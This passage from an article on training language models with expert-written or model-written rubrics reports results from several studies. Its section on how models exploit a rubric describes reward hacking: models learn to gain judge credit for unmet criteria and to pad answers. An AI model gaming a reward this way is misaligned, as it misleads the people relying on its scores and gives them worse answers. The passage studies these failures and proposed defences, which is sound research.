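A simpler reward would be 1 if the search finds the answer and 0 if it doesn't. But GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight queries fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so no query has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that question.

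If each query independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains no difference is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

On a hard question with a 10 per cent success rate, the chance that a group of eight queries carries no signal, because all succeed or all fail, is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Sampling 16 queries would reduce it to about 19 per cent but double the work. At a success rate of 50 per cent, fewer than one group of eight in a hundred carries no signal.

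The problem was worse in the experiment, where only 6.5 per cent of groups contained any difference under the all-or-nothing reward. Questions so hard that every query failed accounted for only about 18 per cent of groups, so every query must have succeeded in roughly 75 per cent. A graded reward helps with those groups too, because it can still give a higher score to a query that puts the answer first than to one that puts it ninth.

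This table gives the results on about 9,000 other questions. Recall@3 is the share of questions for which the first three results included a passage containing the answer, and recall@10 is the same share for the first ten.

| Query | Recall@3 | Recall@10 | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question, unchanged | 71.9% | 83.3% | – |
| Rewritten by a prompted model, no training | 67.9% | 80.6% | – |
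| Trained with the all-or-nothing reward | 68.0% | 80.8% | 6.5% |
| Trained with the automatic graded score | 71.9% | 82.0% | 41.4% |
| Trained with that score and the rubric | 74.0% | 83.9% | 44.6% |

Training with the all-or-nothing reward was hardly better than prompting alone, and both were worse than leaving the question unchanged. Training with the rubric scored six points higher than training with the all-or-nothing reward, but only two points higher than leaving the question unchanged.

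That comparison also changed how the training program handled groups with no signal. It replaced them with new groups for the graded rewards but not for the all-or-nothing reward. The difference between the last two rows, about two points of recall@3, is therefore a fairer estimate of what the rubric contributed. The three rubric weights gave almost the same result, from 73.6 to 74.0 per cent, which makes it less likely that the gain came from a lucky training run.

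The rubric raised the share of groups with a signal only from 41.4 to 44.6 per cent, so most of its benefit must come from what it rewards. Bansal and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The rubric also helped when models were tested on a different target from the one they were trained for. Without it, models trained to get the answer into the first ten results scored 3.0 points lower on recall@3 than models trained to get it into the first three. With the rubric, they scored at most 0.4 points lower.

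Two comparisons are missing, one of which is with a rubric written by a language model. The four criteria are sensible but general advice about search queries, and a model could probably have written them without experts. The paper's appendix describes them as a general-purpose version for the pilot, which a team in a specialist field would replace with its own criteria.

The study also lacks a comparison with the experts' grades alone. The researchers could have given the judge the 100 graded queries as examples, without the reasons, and asked it to grade new ones. Without that comparison, the study doesn't show that asking for reasons was worth the extra time. The researchers say they checked the judge against the experts' grades before training, as one should with any rule, but they don't report how often the two agreed or how many experts took part.

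### Criteria written by experts and by models

Gunjal and colleagues compared human-written criteria with model-written ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 health conversations from HealthBench, a test with criteria written by doctors, and kept another 1,000 for testing.

| Training signal | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
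| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria | 32.0% |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The human-written criteria beat those that a model wrote from the question alone. When the model could also see a reference answer, its criteria did at least as well as the human ones, though the difference of about one point could easily be chance. The test used doctors' criteria, which should have favoured the model trained on the human-written ones.

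A reference answer is a kind of label feedback, so the result suggests that an expert could write or approve a good answer and a language model could derive the criteria from it. Training the model only to imitate experts' answers was much less effective. The study didn't measure how long an answer takes to write compared with a rubric, which a company would need to know before choosing between them.

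Experts seem to notice things that models miss. *AdaRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for tasks such as using websites. Five domain experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks on a five-point scale. Rubrics designed by experts averaged 4.6 for relevance and 4.5 for completeness, compared with 4.3 and 4.1 for the system's own. The experts' rubrics covered more unusual situations, such as websites that require visitors to prove they are human or limit how many requests they can make.

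*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics a model wrote without examples shared little wording with human-written ones and matched them only moderately in meaning. They covered the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria. They may still train a model just as well, because two good rubrics can differ.

Training a model to write rubrics can make it overlook more of what experts ask for. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared the rubrics one model wrote before and after reinforcement learning with 2,504 expert criteria for 419 chat prompts. The rubrics written after training covered fewer of the experts' criteria, and nearly all the loss was in hard rules. The share of rubrics whose second item was a general principle rose from 36 to 53 per cent.

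The case for paying experts to write whole rubrics comes partly from companies that sell this work. One of them, Surge AI, employs the researchers behind *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 prompts, mostly about business writing and scheduling. Training a small model on these raised the share of criteria it met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points and its scores on two outside tests by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The gains are large for only 1,000 prompts, but the study didn't test model-written criteria, so it can't show that the experts were necessary.

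Models can also look up facts they lack. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model searched the web for facts and common mistakes before writing each rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model that spent three rounds writing its own rubrics and training on them did better on tests of expert reasoning than a version trained on GPT-5's rubrics. So rubrics based on public knowledge may need neither an expert nor a stronger model. But a web search wouldn't turn up private knowledge, such as the fact that one company's backup program keeps filling its laptops' disks.

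A compromise is to ask experts for that kind of knowledge and have a model write the rubric. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that can draft a rubric from an expert's rough notes, comments on particular answers or a few example rubrics. The expert could then edit the draft. The engineer would only have to say "it left out the backup program" about one bad answer, much as the chess players gave reasons for single positions.

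### How models exploit a rubric

A rubric used for training must still favor good answers when the model is optimized to score well on it. In the laptop example, an answer that never mentions disk space but meets the other three criteria still scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how models learn to make up for a missing critical item by satisfying easier ones.

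Even when the criteria are good, the judge may be wrong about whether an answer meets them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used three more capable models as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, they counted how often all three panel models rejected the credit that the judge had just started giving the model for a criterion.

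| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science questions | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning to get credit for the wrong things. Its HealthBench score peaked after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

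Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, a criterion required several things and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them, which is the same error as translating the disk rule with `or` instead of `and`. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the other 29 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

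A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers when scoring with the rubric, but the original model's answers when rating overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria for whether an answer includes something. No criterion in these datasets had a negative weight, which probably made it easier to gain points by adding material than to lose them by adding something false.

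A penalty for padding may not be enough, because judges can be poor at recognising it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 invented chatbot conversations. The model identified only 14 per cent of the overlong answers, but 70 per cent of those that were too short.

Researchers have proposed several fixes, some of which are applied before training. At Surge AI, the person who writes a criterion grades an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same grade. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation. The writer had to specify that alliteration meant repeating the stressed consonants at the start of words.

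In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model attacks a rubric by writing a bad answer that meets every criterion. If another model confirms that the answer is bad, a third model changes the rubric to catch it. In the paper's example, the first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so it passes an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. After up to seven rounds of attack and repair, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent. Models wrote all these rubrics, but an expert could use the same attacks to find gaps in her own rubric.

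Another repair, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, is to group criteria so that the program gives an answer credit only if it meets all the criteria in the group. If the engineer groups the disk check with the restart, an answer without the disk check drops from 0.66 to 0.41. An answer that forgets only the restart also drops to 0.41, so she should group criteria only if one is of little use without the other. Mehta and colleagues recommend splitting criteria into the smallest meaningful units but no further, because very small pieces can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong.

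The rubric can also change during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its criteria in response to the model's errors, while keeping what the original rubric was meant to require. It also tests the judge by deleting the part of an answer that had earned credit, and finds that the judge sometimes still gives the credit. The engineer could run the same test by removing the sentence about disk space and scoring the answer again.

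Whichever repair a team uses, it needs a second measure of quality to know when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and tracks the gap between their scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this likelihood stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores did.

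### Guidance in the prompt instead of the weights

Reinforcement learning requires access to a model's weights and a lot of computing power. An expert's guidance can instead go into the prompt, where the expert can read and correct it. Three studies from 2026 do this at least in part, but "expert" doesn't mean the same thing in all three.

The experts in *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) are two people trained to classify conversations with AI companions. They used a codebook, a written guide to the labels and when to use them, to judge things such as how intimate a user's message was. The system turns the codebook into a prompt for a language model. A coder can then correct the model in ordinary language, or the system can improve the prompt using labels the coder has already given.

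Only the second option has been tested in an experiment. A model compared its answers with a coder's labels, looked for patterns in its mistakes and wrote rules to correct them, which the coder could edit. For judgements about self-disclosure, average agreement with new labels rose from 58.5 to 71.5 per cent for one coder and from 56.1 to 63.5 per cent for the other. These gains came from rules the model wrote using label feedback, so the study doesn't show how well the coders' own explanations would have worked.

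The two coders used the same codebook but agreed on only 34.8 per cent of the intimacy labels, which shows how much a written guide can leave open. A prompt adjusted to the first coder's labels matched 75 per cent of that coder's new labels and 41 per cent of the second coder's. The prompt adjusted to the second coder's labels matched 71 per cent of that coder's new labels and 51 per cent of the first coder's. A team that had asked only for the codebook would have missed this disagreement and would still have had to decide whose judgement to follow.

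In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) had human annotators help a model decide whether photographs show breaches of safety rules, such as a worker without a helmet. The rules came from official regulations. When the model was unsure, an annotator could give the correct label or explain it, for example by pointing out that a man handling chemicals had no face mask.

The system looks up earlier explanations for similar photographs and adds them to the prompt. It tests each new explanation on previous photographs and keeps it permanently only if the model's answers remain stable. The same test could show whether an engineer's remark about one laptop makes predictions for other laptops worse.

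The paper reports that explanations raised average accuracy from 46 to 56 per cent even without any training. However, it gives identical averages for a different test, in which the model explained its own answers and received no human feedback. The ten-point gain therefore appears to come from the model's explanations, not from people's.

The comparison with training is more informative. Each model in the first two columns learned from 1,500 examples. People labelled between 863 and 1,008 of these, and the model labelled the rest. The model in the last column was trained on about 4,000 human labels.

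| Photographs | Labels only | Labels and explanations | About 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 85.6% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| Construction | 84.8% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Warehouses | 81.8% | 87.0% | 83.2% |

Explanations added about four or five points and roughly made up for having far fewer labels. The model may have learned assumptions from them that the regulations leave out, since the annotators treated even a single box on a warehouse floor as a breach. But some of the gain could again come from having the model explain itself. The researchers also didn't record how long the explanations took, so it isn't clear whether spending that time on more labels would have helped as much.

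In the third study, *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026), the expert was Claude Opus rather than a person. It advised smaller models on tasks such as querying databases and helping customers. SynAct is mainly a way to choose what to ask the expert about.

SynAct has a smaller model attempt the same task eight times. It finds points where the model took different actions in the same situation, and measures how strongly the choice of action is linked to the final result. If four attempts open one database table and end with one answer, while the other four open a different table and end with another, that choice is worth asking about, but not if all eight end with the same answer. This method doesn't require knowing the right answer, and it works even when every attempt fails, as long as they fail in different ways.

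The expert sees the most important choices together and writes two to four lines of advice, along with a description of the mistake the advice should prevent. The smaller model first tries each new task without the advice. If it fails, it checks its attempt for the described mistake. If the mistake is there, the model tries again with the advice in its prompt.

Across four kinds of task and four smaller models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points after one round of advice. The paper's main figure of 11.7 points is probably too high, because it uses the best of up to ten rounds for each combination of task and model, chosen by test results. Some of the gain may also come from having a second try rather than from the advice. In the final version, asking about randomly chosen decisions worked about as well after one round as asking about the ones SynAct picked.

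Holding the advice back until the model fails seems useful. When the researchers always included it, the model failed 32 to 36 database tasks that it had solved without the advice. When they added it only after a failed first attempt, this never happened, but only because the benchmark showed which first attempts had succeeded. An office assistant that tells an employee to restart her laptop usually gets no signal about whether that worked.

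Liu and colleagues suggest that a person could do the expert's part, since it consists of reading a few decisions and writing a few lines, but they haven't tried it.
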